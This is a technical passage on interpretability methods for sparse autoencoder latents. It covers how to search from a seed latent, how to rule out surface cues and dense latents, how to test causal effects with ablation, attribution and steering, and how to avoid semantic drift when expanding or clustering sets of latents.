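| Reasoning with "wait" | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Reasoning without "wait" | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Other text with "wait" | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Other text without "wait" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

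Word insertion compares only the last two rows. It correctly identifies the latent for "wait", but it also marks the mixed latent as driven by words, even though it has an activation of 4 on reasoning without the word. Only paraphrasing reasoning texts reveals this, and the study did that only for candidates whose response to inserted words was negligible. It would have missed any mixed latents among the other 45 to 90 per cent of candidates. The paper accepts that such latents may exist, and that many latents together may represent reasoning even if no single one does.

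The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect word detectors. They model an activation as the sum of a cue, which always points in the same direction, and a variable part, which is spread over many directions because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. An SAE with an L1 penalty shrinks every entry by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero.

Suppose the cue has size 1, the rest has a typical total size of 1 spread over 100 directions, and the penalty removes 0.3 from each entry. The cue keeps a value of 0.7, or 49 per cent of its squared size. The other entries are typically about 0.1 each, so only about 1 in 370 exceeds 0.3 and survives, and together they keep about 0.04 per cent of their squared size. This calculation assumes that the SAE already contains exactly the right directions and ignores how training might combine them. It explains why a search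 for a complex behaviour is likely to turn up word detectors, but it doesn't prove that an SAE can represent nothing else.

The mixed latent in the table is a partial match for a search. Whether to keep it depends on how much its activation changes when the property varies and the cue stays the same.

### Latents that are active on much of the text

Some latents match almost any seed because they are active so often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent dense if it is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Such a latent easily passes a filter that requires activity in several prompts. If a latent is active on 10 per cent of tokens, and its activity on each token is independent of the others, it has a 96 per cent chance of being active at least once in a 30-token prompt and about an 80 per cent chance of being active at least once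 in each of five such prompts.

The paper finds that dense latents represent real signals in the model. The researchers removed the directions of the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense latents, but when they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned many. Some dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others track a word's part of speech, or raise or lower the scores of output tokens that begin with a certain letter. Any of these latents can match a seed by coincidence. For example, if the property always appears in the first sentence of the seed texts, a latent that tracks position will match it.

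Context-binding latents are particularly misleading because their meaning seems to change from text to text. Sun and colleagues show one latent that was active on facts about a casino and another that was active on a search for a buyer. In a different text, the same two latents were active on healthcare and on a press conference. When the researchers steered the model with one of the latents, a language model compared the continuation with passages that had activated each latent, to judge which it matched. The match was unclear in 4 per cent of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 71 per cent when they came from other texts. Someone whose seeds all came from the healthcare text could easily mistake one of these for a healthcare latent, so seeds should come from several documents.

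A simple correction is to divide a candidate's rate of activity on the seed's tokens by its rate on all tokens. A dense latent active on 60 per cent of the seed's tokens and 50 per cent of all tokens scores 1.2, while a rarer one active on 30 per cent and 0.1 per cent respectively scores 300. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* instead compares each candidate with latents that are active about equally often, and excludes dense latents from the comparison.

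Latents can also match because they are active at the same position. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found 62 latents that were active almost exclusively on the special token that opens every text. Any two of them will nearly always be active together, whatever else they represent. Excluding the first token when computing activation similarity removes these matches.

Common properties also cause false matches. People appear in so many photographs that a latent for umbrellas or pavements can look like a latent for people. In *SPARC* (2025), which trains SAEs to share concepts between models, more than 500 latents were labelled "person" and nearly 300 "car", but some of them also responded to pictures that contained neither.

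### Neurons with several meanings

A search from a polysemantic seed can return candidates that share the wrong meaning. Bykov and colleagues note that their distance, like other distances between components, doesn't account for this. It averages over all the top images, even when those images show different subjects.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) separate a neuron's meanings before describing them. They collect 1,000 texts from the top 1 per cent of the neuron's activations, convert them into vectors with a text-embedding model and sort these into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster from its 20 most activating texts. PRISM gave several unrelated descriptions for a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had called "possibly monosemantic", including one about quantities and one about the words "a" and "an".

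A language model wrote ten texts to fit each description, and the test compared the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of each neuron's five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, against 0.64 for an older method that gives one description per neuron. With this many texts, choosing the best of five would by itself raise the AUC of useless descriptions only from 0.50 to about 0.61. For SAE latents, the best of the five was no better than a single description from another method (0.57 against 0.57, and 0.54 against 0.58), perhaps because the SAE had already separated some of the meanings.

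A researcher can use the same clusters in a search. They sort the seed's top texts into clusters, choose the cluster with the intended meaning, and score candidates only on that cluster. This rules out candidates that are active only on the other clusters.

### Labels based on the strongest activations

A label can also make two latents look more alike than they are. Templeton and colleagues illustrated each latent with examples from the 20 texts that activated it most. Their grades for a wider range of activating texts ran from 0 (the label was irrelevant) to 3 (it fitted cleanly).

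Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected to calling one of these latents "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", which he compared to calling water "the drowning liquid". Judging by eye from the published chart of grades, he estimated that the label fitted fewer than 10 per cent of the latent's activations. A typical text that activated it had a grade of 0. He accepted that the latent represents the bridge when its activation is very high.

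This matters most when people use the latent as a detector. An alarm that goes off whenever a latent for code errors is active will produce many false positives if the latent's weak activations are responses to other things.

In the discussion below *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one commenter argues that strong activations should count for more, because removing weak ones harms the model's predictions less. The commenter proposes dividing the total activation on texts about the bridge by the total on all texts. Suppose 10 per cent of a latent's activations are on texts about the bridge and have a strength of 10, while the rest have a strength of 0.5. The label fits 10 per cent of the activations if all count equally, but 1/(1 + 0.45), or 69 per cent, if they are weighted by strength.

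Both figures are correct. The weighted share is better for judging what the latent mostly contributes to the model, and the plain share is better for an alarm that should go off at any activity. According to the reply, weak activations still matter because later layers may combine them with other latents.

As a further check, Aizi proposed searching a large collection of texts for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the latent's activation at each occurrence. Unlike the grades, this would roughly measure the latent's recall.

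Labels improve when the labelling model is given more than the top-activating examples. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI found that labels for GPT-2 latents based only on the top activations were too narrow and did worse than labels based on examples from the whole activation range. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the labelling model ten documents that activate the latent and ten that do not. It also tells the model to consider the words before the active tokens, since a latent may be active on "stop" only after "don't".

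### Tests for a candidate

Suppose a search seeded with chatbot replies that decline a request returns a latent that seems to represent refusal. Most of those replies contain "I'm sorry". Five kinds of text can show whether the latent responds to more than that phrase.

| Texts | Example | Sign of a false match |
|---|---|---|
| Matched negatives | The same kind of request, but the chatbot helps | The latent is just as active |
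| Paraphrases without the cue | A refusal that contains no apology | The latent is inactive |
| The cue without the property | "I'm sorry to hear about your dog" | The latent is active |
| Near neighbours | Texts that activate similar latents, such as one for warnings | The latent is active |
| Samples from the whole activation range | Refusals and other texts with weak, medium and strong activations | Only the strongest are refusals |

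Matched negatives are most informative when the two texts in a pair differ in only one way, as in the watermark photographs. A second reader needs to check paraphrases, because a language model asked to remove a cue may also remove the property.

EleutherAI has a test for single-word cues that doesn't require carefully written text. It puts a word that activates the latent among 19 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and checks whether the latent is still active. If the latent is active on almost all of these scrambles, it responds to the word regardless of context. In GPT-2, a substantial share of the latents in early layers behaved this way. Inactivity on the scrambles rules out only a single-word cue, since a latent for a phrase such as "I need to" would also be inactive on them.

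Near neighbours are useful because random negatives rarely include the difficult cases. Suppose someone labels the latent for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" as "the word *stop*". If one text in 200 contains "stop" in some other context, a sample of 20 random negatives has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one, so the label will usually seem precise. EleutherAI proposed taking counterexamples from latents with similar decoder directions. The researcher collects texts that activate a neighbour, keeps those on which the candidate is inactive and checks whether the label wrongly covers them. To test the candidate itself, the researcher keeps the neighbour's texts that lack the property and checks whether any of them activate the candidate. EleutherAI's trial did not fully account for neighbours being active on the same texts, so it is worth checking that the property is absent.

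*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) combines harder negatives with samples from the whole activation range. It divides a latent's activations into ten bands by strength and takes four texts from one band. It then adds an intruder, a text that activates other latents but not this one, and asks a language model to find it. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Repeating the test on each band of a candidate latent would show how strong an activation has to be before the texts have something recognisable in common. That strength is a reasonable threshold for using the latent as a detector.

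A few texts of each kind can expose a bad candidate, but they are only weak evidence that a candidate is good. If a latent stays inactive on all 20 texts that have the cue but not the property, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its error rate for such texts is still 14 per cent. With 300 texts and no errors, the limit falls to 1 per cent.

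## Testing whether a match does the same job in the model

A candidate can pass every test for surface cues and still do a different job from the seed, because those tests only measure when it is active. To find out what it does, a researcher has to change it and look at the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives two examples from Google's Gemma 2 models. One latent is strongly active on the word "primary". Adding a moderate amount of its direction to the activations for "She saw a" had no relevant effect, and adding a large amount made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent is not especially active on the word "hair", but adding its direction produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. A search based on activations would return the first latent for "primary" and miss the second for "hair".

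### Attribution, ablation and steering

Ablation, which sets a latent's activation to zero, shows what the latent contributed on a particular input. An SAE doesn't reconstruct activations exactly, so replacing them with its reconstruction changes the model's output even when nothing is ablated. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares two reconstructions that differ only in whether the latent is ablated.

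Attribution estimates the effect of an ablation without performing it. The researcher picks an output number, usually the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens, a and b. The gradient of this difference shows how quickly it changes with each number in the activation vector x. A latent's attribution is its activation multiplied by the inner product of its decoder direction and the gradient:

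$$A_i(x) = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x(\ell_a - \ell_b)$$

If a latent has an activation of 4 and the inner product is 0.3, its attribution is 1.2, so ablating it should lower the logit difference by about 1.2. A latent with an activation of 10 and an inner product of 0.01 has an attribution of only 0.1.

Steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the activations, even where the latent is inactive. It shows whether the direction can produce an effect, while ablation shows whether the model was relying on the latent.

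| Test | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attribution | One forward and one backward pass per prompt, for all latents together |
| Ablation | One forward pass for each active latent at each position |
| Steering | One forward pass per latent, prompt and strength to see the next token; a whole generated text to see more |

With 300 active latents per token, ablating every one on a 20-token prompt takes 6,000 forward passes, so attribution usually comes first.

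### The Kobe Bryant example

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the incomplete sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They measured how much each latent contributed to the model favouring the right answer, "Sacramento", over "Albany". The five latents with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are roughly the steps needed to work out the answer.

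Ranking latents by activation would have hidden most of these steps. The Lakers latent ranked 70th and the California latent 97th. Of the ten latents with the largest ablation effects, three were among the ten most active, and eight were among the ten with the highest attribution. Across the paper's case studies, the correlation between attribution and ablation effects was 0.8.

Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. When they used some other baseline tokens instead of "Albany", they also found latents broadly related to trivia questions or places. On some other prompts, they found mainly latents for the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between.

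### Selecting latents by their effects

Guo and colleagues made a broader comparison in October 2026, with four models and eleven tasks such as naming capitals and doing arithmetic. They predicted the effect of ablating single latents from the gradient and, separately, from a linear probe fitted to the activations. Among ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe did worse than guessing partly because it read only the last token. It therefore predicted no change for any latent active only on earlier tokens, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

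More data would not fully solve the problem. Suppose two numbers in the activation are always equal on natural text, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first predicts the output perfectly, but changing the first number alone does not affect the output. No amount of natural text can reveal this, because the two numbers never differ on it.

The ranking method also affected which latents came first. In 28 comparisons, Guo and colleagues steered with each shortlisted latent at a strength based on its maximum activation. The latent with the highest attribution had the largest effect in 16 comparisons, the top latent by the activation-based statistic used to make the shortlist in 3, and the top latent by probe weight in 1.

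Arad and colleagues use an output score to select latents. They list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction would favour most if it fed straight into the output. They then steer strongly with the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the highest-ranked of these tokens becomes. They also compute an input score, which is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on the list. Few latents score highly on both. Input scores tend to be high in early layers and output scores in late ones.

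Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The paper's headline improvement of two to three times is larger because it is measured against lower scores from an earlier study.

Later results for the output score are mixed. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) got better steering in three models by selecting latents by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model judge each latent from descriptions of both its inputs and its effects. This method did 30.5 per cent better than the output score and 23.2 per cent better than no filter across all possible shares of latents kept, so the output score must have done about 6 per cent worse than no filter. The output score is a useful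 screen, but a low score on one neutral prompt is not enough to rule out a candidate.

All these methods identify latents with large effects, but the goal of a search is to find latents whose effects resemble the seed's. Even one latent's effects can vary by context. Hoang and colleagues ablated latents in Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and found that few changed the logits in one consistent direction. Latents for facts, such as which country a city is in, usually had effects in several directions. Latents for operations, such as copying a word, had more scattered effects because the right output depends on the word being copied. Two copying latents could do the same job but have different average effects if those were measured on different prompts. Their effects therefore need to be compared prompt by prompt, as in the causal similarity formula.

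### Changing one concept in an image

Another kind of intervention changes the input rather than the model. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* matches latents to concepts that people have labelled in photographs, such as a striped belly on a bird. It then edits the photographs to see whether those latents respond to the concept itself.

The method picks latents one at a time. It starts with the latent that best fits the labels, giving precision more weight than recall. It then sets aside the labelled images on which that latent is active and picks the latent that best fits the rest. It stops when another latent no longer improves the F1 of the whole set, or after three latents.

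For example, suppose 10 photographs show striped bellies. Latent A is active on 6 of them and nowhere else, and latent B is active on 5 of the same 6. Latent C is active on 3 of the other 4 and on one unrelated photograph. A and B have the best individual scores, but together they cover only 6 photographs, for an F1 of 0.75. The method picks A and then C, which cover 9 with one false positive, for an F1 of 0.9.

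For the test, an image generator changed one attribute of a bird or removed one kind of object from a scene. This gave 2,933 usable pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. A set of latents counts as active if any member is. The score is the average change in the set for the added concept, minus the average change in the set for the removed one:

$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

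If changing solid bellies to striped ones switches the "striped" set on in 50 of 100 pairs and off in 5, then Δ_add is 0.45. If the "solid" set switches off in 40 pairs and on in 10, Δ_rem is −0.30 and the score is 0.75. Scene edits only remove objects, so Δ_add is set to zero for them.

Scores were near zero for untrained SAEs and random activations, and clearly higher for trained SAEs. In one type of SAE trained on the bird images, larger dictionaries fitted the labels better, but their scores on the edited images fell sharply.

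In the same test, latents for unedited concepts switched on or off in 12 per cent of cases for scenes and 21 per cent for birds. One case in five is a lot for a latent that is supposed to respond to a single attribute, though the paper calls these rates low. Some of these changes may come from imperfect edits. In a blind check of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, reviewers rejected about one in ten.

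In one SAE, the four images that most strongly activated the best match for "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one had no visible ball. Editing out the ball and leaving the court would show which of the two the latent responds to. Testing whether the model uses the latent would still require an ablation.

### When other components compensate

Ablating an important component may change the output very little, because later components make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this for whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for single attention heads in several families of models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. In Rushing and Nanda's experiments, this amount varied greatly between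 tokens, and ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction.

Rushing and Nanda attributed possibly 30 per cent of this repair to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the output. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Replacing a head's output with zeros can distort the scale more than replacing it with the head's average output or its output on another text.

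Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already working against the ablated one. They studied one or two neurons in each of four models that carry over half of the model's judgement of whether a statement is true. They varied the neurons' signal λ from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it no longer separates true from false, to −1, its value for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

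$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

With an own value of 1 and a γ of −2, the component contributes −1 normally, +1 when the signal is gone and +3 when it is reversed. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, even though it seems to compensate for the change in the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

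Zero, average and resampled ablations each set λ to a different value, so a researcher should use the same kind for the seed and the candidate. If the candidate's effect is small, the researcher should also ablate it together with its closest matches. These groups should be small because Chanin found that two standard scores based on ablating 500 latents got worse as an SAE was trained, which suggests that such large ablations measure something other than the latents' quality.

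### Steering outside the normal range

Strong steering can produce activations that never occur on ordinary text. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to say it was the bridge. This shows that the direction is related to the bridge, but it is weak evidence of what the latent does at normal strength. Guo and colleagues found that attribution predicted steering effects well at a strength equal to the maximum activation. At five times that strength, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for 65 to 74 per cent of the latents on their shortlists.

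The kind of effect can change too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that was active when the model said it was only an AI. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of answers to questions about the model's identity contained this disclaimer. Adding more of the latent's direction eventually reduced this to zero, and at an intermediate strength some answers sounded like a contemplative philosopher. Many of the steered answers were not fully coherent. Common checks for repetition and length detected no breakdown even when the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal, so researchers should measure that variety as well.

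Steering in a random direction that distorts the activations equally is a useful control. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered against three latents for philosophical and AI-related talk while the model wrote recipes and repair instructions. At the same strength, steering against any one latent left the texts intact, but steering against all three filled 7 of 72 texts with placeholders, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions. The size of the distortion alone therefore does not explain the placeholders. They conclude that the three latents are jointly necessary for meaningful text. But latents for philosophical talk are probably inactive in a recipe, so the damage may come from pushing the activations in an unusual direction rather than from removing something the model needed.

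### The same effect by different routes

Two components can make the same token more likely for different reasons. In the Kobe Bryant example, the latents for the player, his team and California all made "Sacramento" more likely, though they represent different steps. Templeton and colleagues also asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team (Boston). The player and team latents again had the largest effects, but the California latent had little effect. A second prompt that needs only some of the same steps can therefore separate candidates that look alike on the first.

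Steering can also act through word associations. Arad and colleagues steered with a latent for "contact", and the model kept writing "lenses", presumably because "contact lenses" is a common phrase. Someone looking for latents that promote "lenses" could mistake this latent for one about eyesight. Checking its effect on several related words, such as "glasses" and "optician", would help expose the mistake.

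### When to drop a candidate

A candidate with no effect on the output may still be useful as a detector. But if the aim is to find components that do the same job as the seed, a researcher should drop a candidate that fails both of these tests on fresh prompts where it is active:

- Ablating it changes the seed's target output more than ablating random latents with similar activations.
- Adding it to a group of its closest matches makes the effect of ablating the group larger.

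A candidate should also be rejected if its effect is not specific. Bal divides the effect on the target by the effect on everything else. If ablating a supposed refusal latent lowers the logits of refusal words by 0.5 and those of unrelated words by 0.45, the ratio is only 1.1, and the effect is hard to distinguish from general damage.

The third reason to drop a candidate is that its effects don't go in the same direction as the seed's. If the direction were random on each of 20 independent prompts, a candidate would agree with the seed on at least 15 of them about 2 per cent of the time, so about 4 of 200 unrelated candidates would pass a threshold of 15. Requiring agreement on 18 prompts cuts the expected number to about 0.04, but it also rejects some true matches whose effects vary with context. A candidate whose effects consistently go the opposite way is not a match, but it may be a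 component that normally works against the seed.

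## Growing the set without drifting off the subject

A candidate that passes the tests becomes a known example, so a researcher can search again from it. Each round can find related latents that were too far from the first seed to score well, but it can also add latents that resemble only the newest members of the set.

### Neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

The simplest way to widen a set is to look at the nearest neighbours of each member. Templeton and colleagues mapped the neighbourhoods of several latents by the cosine similarity between decoder vectors. They found latents for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County were farther out, followed by tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland. This ordering doesn't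 show where to stop, because a search for San Francisco landmarks should end before Lake Tahoe but a search for tourist attractions should continue to Skye.

The neighbourhood of a latent for immunology had clearer groups. One was about people with weakened immune systems. Latents for particular diseases such as colds and flu were on one side of it, followed by immune responses and then organ systems. Antibodies were on the other side, followed by techniques such as vaccination. A group for legal and social "immunity", which shares only a word with the seed, was well apart from all of these.

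The latents near one for inner conflict did not form clean groups. Latents for balancing trade-offs lay near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, and farther from those for guilt, reluctance and emotional struggle. A search from this seed could drift from one theme to the next, with no gap between them at which to set a threshold. Templeton and colleagues write that neighbours consistently shared a meaning or context, but they judged this by reading the maps and did not count how many neighbours were unrelated.

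### Using several members at once

Once the set has several members, a researcher can rank candidates by their cosine with the closest member or with the average of all the members. The two rankings can differ. Suppose five seeds each have a cosine of 0.5 with one another. Candidate A has a cosine of 0.5 with all five, while candidate B has 0.7 with the first seed and 0.35 with the rest. Ranking by closest member puts B first, with 0.7 to A's 0.5. The average of the five seeds has a length of √((1 + 4 × 0.5)/5), or 0.77, so A's cosine with it is 0.5/0.77 = 0.65 and B's is 0.42/0.77 = 0.54. Ranking by the average puts A first because it shares more of what the seeds have in common, whereas B mostly resembles one of them.

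Averaging the members works badly when they do not cluster around a single direction. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the language model Mistral-7B represents the months as a ring in calendar order. January and July point in roughly opposite directions in the plane of the ring. Twelve evenly spaced months average to zero in that plane, so their average keeps only what they share outside it.

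For a family like this, the researcher can instead measure how much of a candidate's direction lies in the space that the seeds span. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole dictionary by grouping decoder directions that share a low-dimensional space, rather than directions close to a common centre. But the projection expected by chance grows with the number of seeds. In 768 dimensions, a random unit vector's projection onto the space spanned by 10 seeds has a length of about 0.11. With 100 seeds, the length is about 0.36.

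### How far a match of a match can be

Cosine similarity does not carry over from one step to the next. If x is the seed, z a match and y a match of that match, Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, gives the lowest possible cosine between the first and the last:

$$\cos(x,y) \ge \cos(x,z)\cos(z,y) - \sqrt{\big(1-\cos^2(x,z)\big)\big(1-\cos^2(z,y)\big)}$$

With a cosine of 0.7 at both steps, the bound is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45.6 degrees, so two steps that turn the same way end up about 91 degrees from the seed.

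The second step may go in a different direction from the first. If it departs from the first match in a direction unrelated to the seed, the second match's cosine with the seed is the product of the two steps' cosines. The table compares these cases.

| Cosine at each step | Lowest after two steps | Lowest after three | Unrelated turns, two steps | Unrelated turns, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
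| 0.8 | 0.28 | −0.35 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | −0.73 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

If each step moves to a latent whose cosine with the previous one is 0.7, and the steps turn in unrelated directions, the cosine with the starting latent falls to 0.17 after five steps. That is about what chance alone produces in a GPT-2 dictionary of 32,768 latents. The cosine can fall further in real chains, because the steps may all turn in the same direction. This happens, for example, once a few latents about law have entered a set about immunology, since their neighbours are mostly about law too.

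### Drift in word lists

Computational linguists ran into this problem when growing lists of words automatically. Their programs started from a few words of one category, found the phrases those words appeared in, collected other words from the same phrases, and repeated the process. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, give the example of a list of women's first names that may begin to fill with names of flowers once it includes "Iris" and "Rose". Curran and colleagues had named this problem semantic drift in 2007.

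McIntosh and Curran grew word lists for ten biomedical categories, including antibodies, cell types and tumours, from 16 million abstracts. Each list began with five hand-picked words and gained five more in each of 200 rounds. Two specialists judged the results, and precision fell from 90.3 per cent for the first 200 words to 62.0 per cent for words 801 to 1,000.

To detect drift, they compared each new word t with the first n words on the list and with the m most recent ones:

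$$\mathrm{drift}(t,n,m) = \frac{\text{average similarity of } t \text{ to the first } n \text{ words}}{\text{average similarity of } t \text{ to the last } m \text{ words}}$$

A low ratio means the word resembles the recent additions much more than the early ones. Words with a ratio below 0.2 were discarded, either after the list was complete or before they were added to it. The results below are for n = 100 and m = 5.

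| Words on the list | Precision without the filter | Filter applied afterwards | Filter applied during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 90.3% | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| 401–600 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 801–1,000 | 62.0% | 62.1% | 79.3% |

Filtering after the search removed many wrong words, but other wrong words took their places. Filtering during the search also kept out any words that the rejected ones would have brought in. For antibodies, precision late in the search rose from 41.5 to 87.5 per cent.

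The same ratio works for latents, with decoder cosine or activation similarity in place of word similarity. A candidate whose average similarity is 0.6 to the last five members and 0.15 to the first twenty has a ratio of 0.25. McIntosh and Curran chose their threshold of 0.2 by trial on word lists, so a search for latents needs its own threshold.

### Keeping a growing set on the subject

One safeguard is to compare every candidate with the original seeds as well as with the member that led to it. For example, a candidate might need a cosine of at least 0.7 with some member and at least 0.4 with the average of the seeds. But five seeds may be too few for this. McIntosh and Curran found that comparing new words with only the first five was inadequate, and that comparing them with the first 100 worked best. A search for latents rarely has 100 early members, but it can use first-round matches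 that passed every test as additional seeds.

Requiring support from several seeds guards against errors from a single ambiguous one. A latent for legal immunity may be close to a seed that responds to the word "immune", but it is unlikely to be close to seeds for vaccines and antibodies too. In a version of this approach, McIntosh and Curran drew 50 random sets of seeds from the top 500 words of a first list, grew a new list from each set, and ranked words by how many lists contained them. Precision for words 801 to 1,000 rose from 62.0 to 72.1 per cent.

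Voting also makes the result depend less on which seeds the researcher picks. With ten random sets of correct seeds, the precision of the same algorithm's first 100 words ranged from 79 to 94 per cent. A researcher with only one set of seeds cannot tell where in such a range the search falls.

Another approach is to grow several sets in parallel without letting them overlap, which Murphy and Curran tested on categories of words in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*. A researcher who knows that "immunity" has a legal sense could start a second set from a legal latent and give each disputed candidate to the closer set. This works only for neighbouring subjects that someone has thought of. Similarly, Kiso, Shimbo and colleagues (2011) note in *HITS-based Seed Selection and Stop List Construction for Bootstrapping* that good seeds and lists of forbidden words both reduce drift but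 generally need human supervision.

Limiting the number of rounds takes no extra work. Two rounds are usually enough at a threshold of 0.7, because a match found in the third may have little in common with the seed.

Finally, the researcher can estimate recall by hiding some of the seeds. With ten seeds, the researcher can run ten searches, hiding a different seed each time. If eight searches recover the hidden seed, the estimated recall is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 44 to 97 per cent. Hiding all the seeds of one kind together, such as every seed about vaccines, makes the test harder, because a hidden seed is easy to find when a near-copy remains in the set.

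### Clustering the whole dictionary

A researcher can also divide the dictionary into clusters once and look up the cluster that contains the seed, instead of growing a set outwards. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* describes an attempt to do this with decoder directions alone. HDBSCAN is an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves the others ungrouped as "noise". In its best layer of GPT-2 Small, it grouped about 35 per cent of the latents. In every layer of Gemma-2-2B, it left more than 90 per cent ungrouped, so most seeds there would have no cluster.

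The clusters that did form were often easy to understand. One contained 17 latents for compass directions: four for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. Another contained eight latents for days of the week and the word "yesterday". The post calls this reverse splitting because each cluster can stand in for one broader latent from a smaller dictionary.

A third cluster held 11 latents, several of them about cooking. Others had labels about punctuation, numbers or spatial relations, but the researchers concluded that the whole cluster was about cooking. They may be right, since labels for single latents are often poor. But recipes contain many numbers and punctuation marks, so some of these latents may respond to what their labels describe. Comparing their activity on recipes and on other lists of quantities would help show which explanation is right.

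Tight clusters can also form around a word. For example, one cluster in GPT-2 Small contains latents for different uses of "side", such as a side of an argument or a side in a contest. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examines 3.5 million latents in five models and reports that latents for a single word and its variants cluster more tightly than others. The densest clusters are therefore the most likely to share only a surface cue.

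Other researchers cluster latents by when they are active. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one latent is active helps predict whether another is. It keeps the top 1 per cent of pairs, divides the resulting network into communities and drops those with fewer than four latents, which leaves 814 clusters.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) links any two latents in a driving model whose activations have a correlation above 0.35, then treats every connected group of at least three as a cluster. Clusters can drift because two latents can be joined through a chain of others. A correlation is a cosine between centred lists of activations, so Schubert's bound applies to it. In principle, two latents that each correlate at 0.35 with a third can have a correlation of about −0.75 with each other. Chains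 seem to have done little harm here, since a second method, which finds densely linked groups without a threshold, gave 94.3 per cent of the latents the same label as the first.

The four clusters, with 64, 36, 34 and 27 latents, matched the car's planned route. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster identified whether the route went straight, left or right with 98.3 per cent accuracy. The accuracies for the three routes imply that the route went straight in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the scenes, so the 92.9 per cent for left turns and 86.4 per cent for right turns are better evidence than the overall figure that the clusters correspond to the route.

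### Filtering before grouping

Latents for punctuation and formatting are active alongside almost everything, so they can connect unrelated groups. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) removed them first. The target was a biology textbook, and textbooks on world history and physical geology served as contrasts. A latent made the shortlist if it did well on at least one of three measures: how active it was in the biology text, how much more active it was there than in the other two books, and how strongly its activity was concentrated in particular chapters.

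Each shortlisted latent then got a file with its proposed label, passages from the biology book that activated it, and passages from the contrasting books. An automated review checked whether the concept was visible in the biology passages, belonged to biology rather than being only background, and was distinctive compared with the other books. Only latents that passed went into a graph that links those active in the same sentences or chapters.

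Winnicki and colleagues weight each link by dividing the number of passages in which both latents are active by the number in which at least one is. If one latent is active in 20 passages, another in 30, and both in 10, the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. A latent active in 1,000 passages, including all 20 of the first latent's, has a link to the first of only 0.02. This keeps very common latents from dominating.

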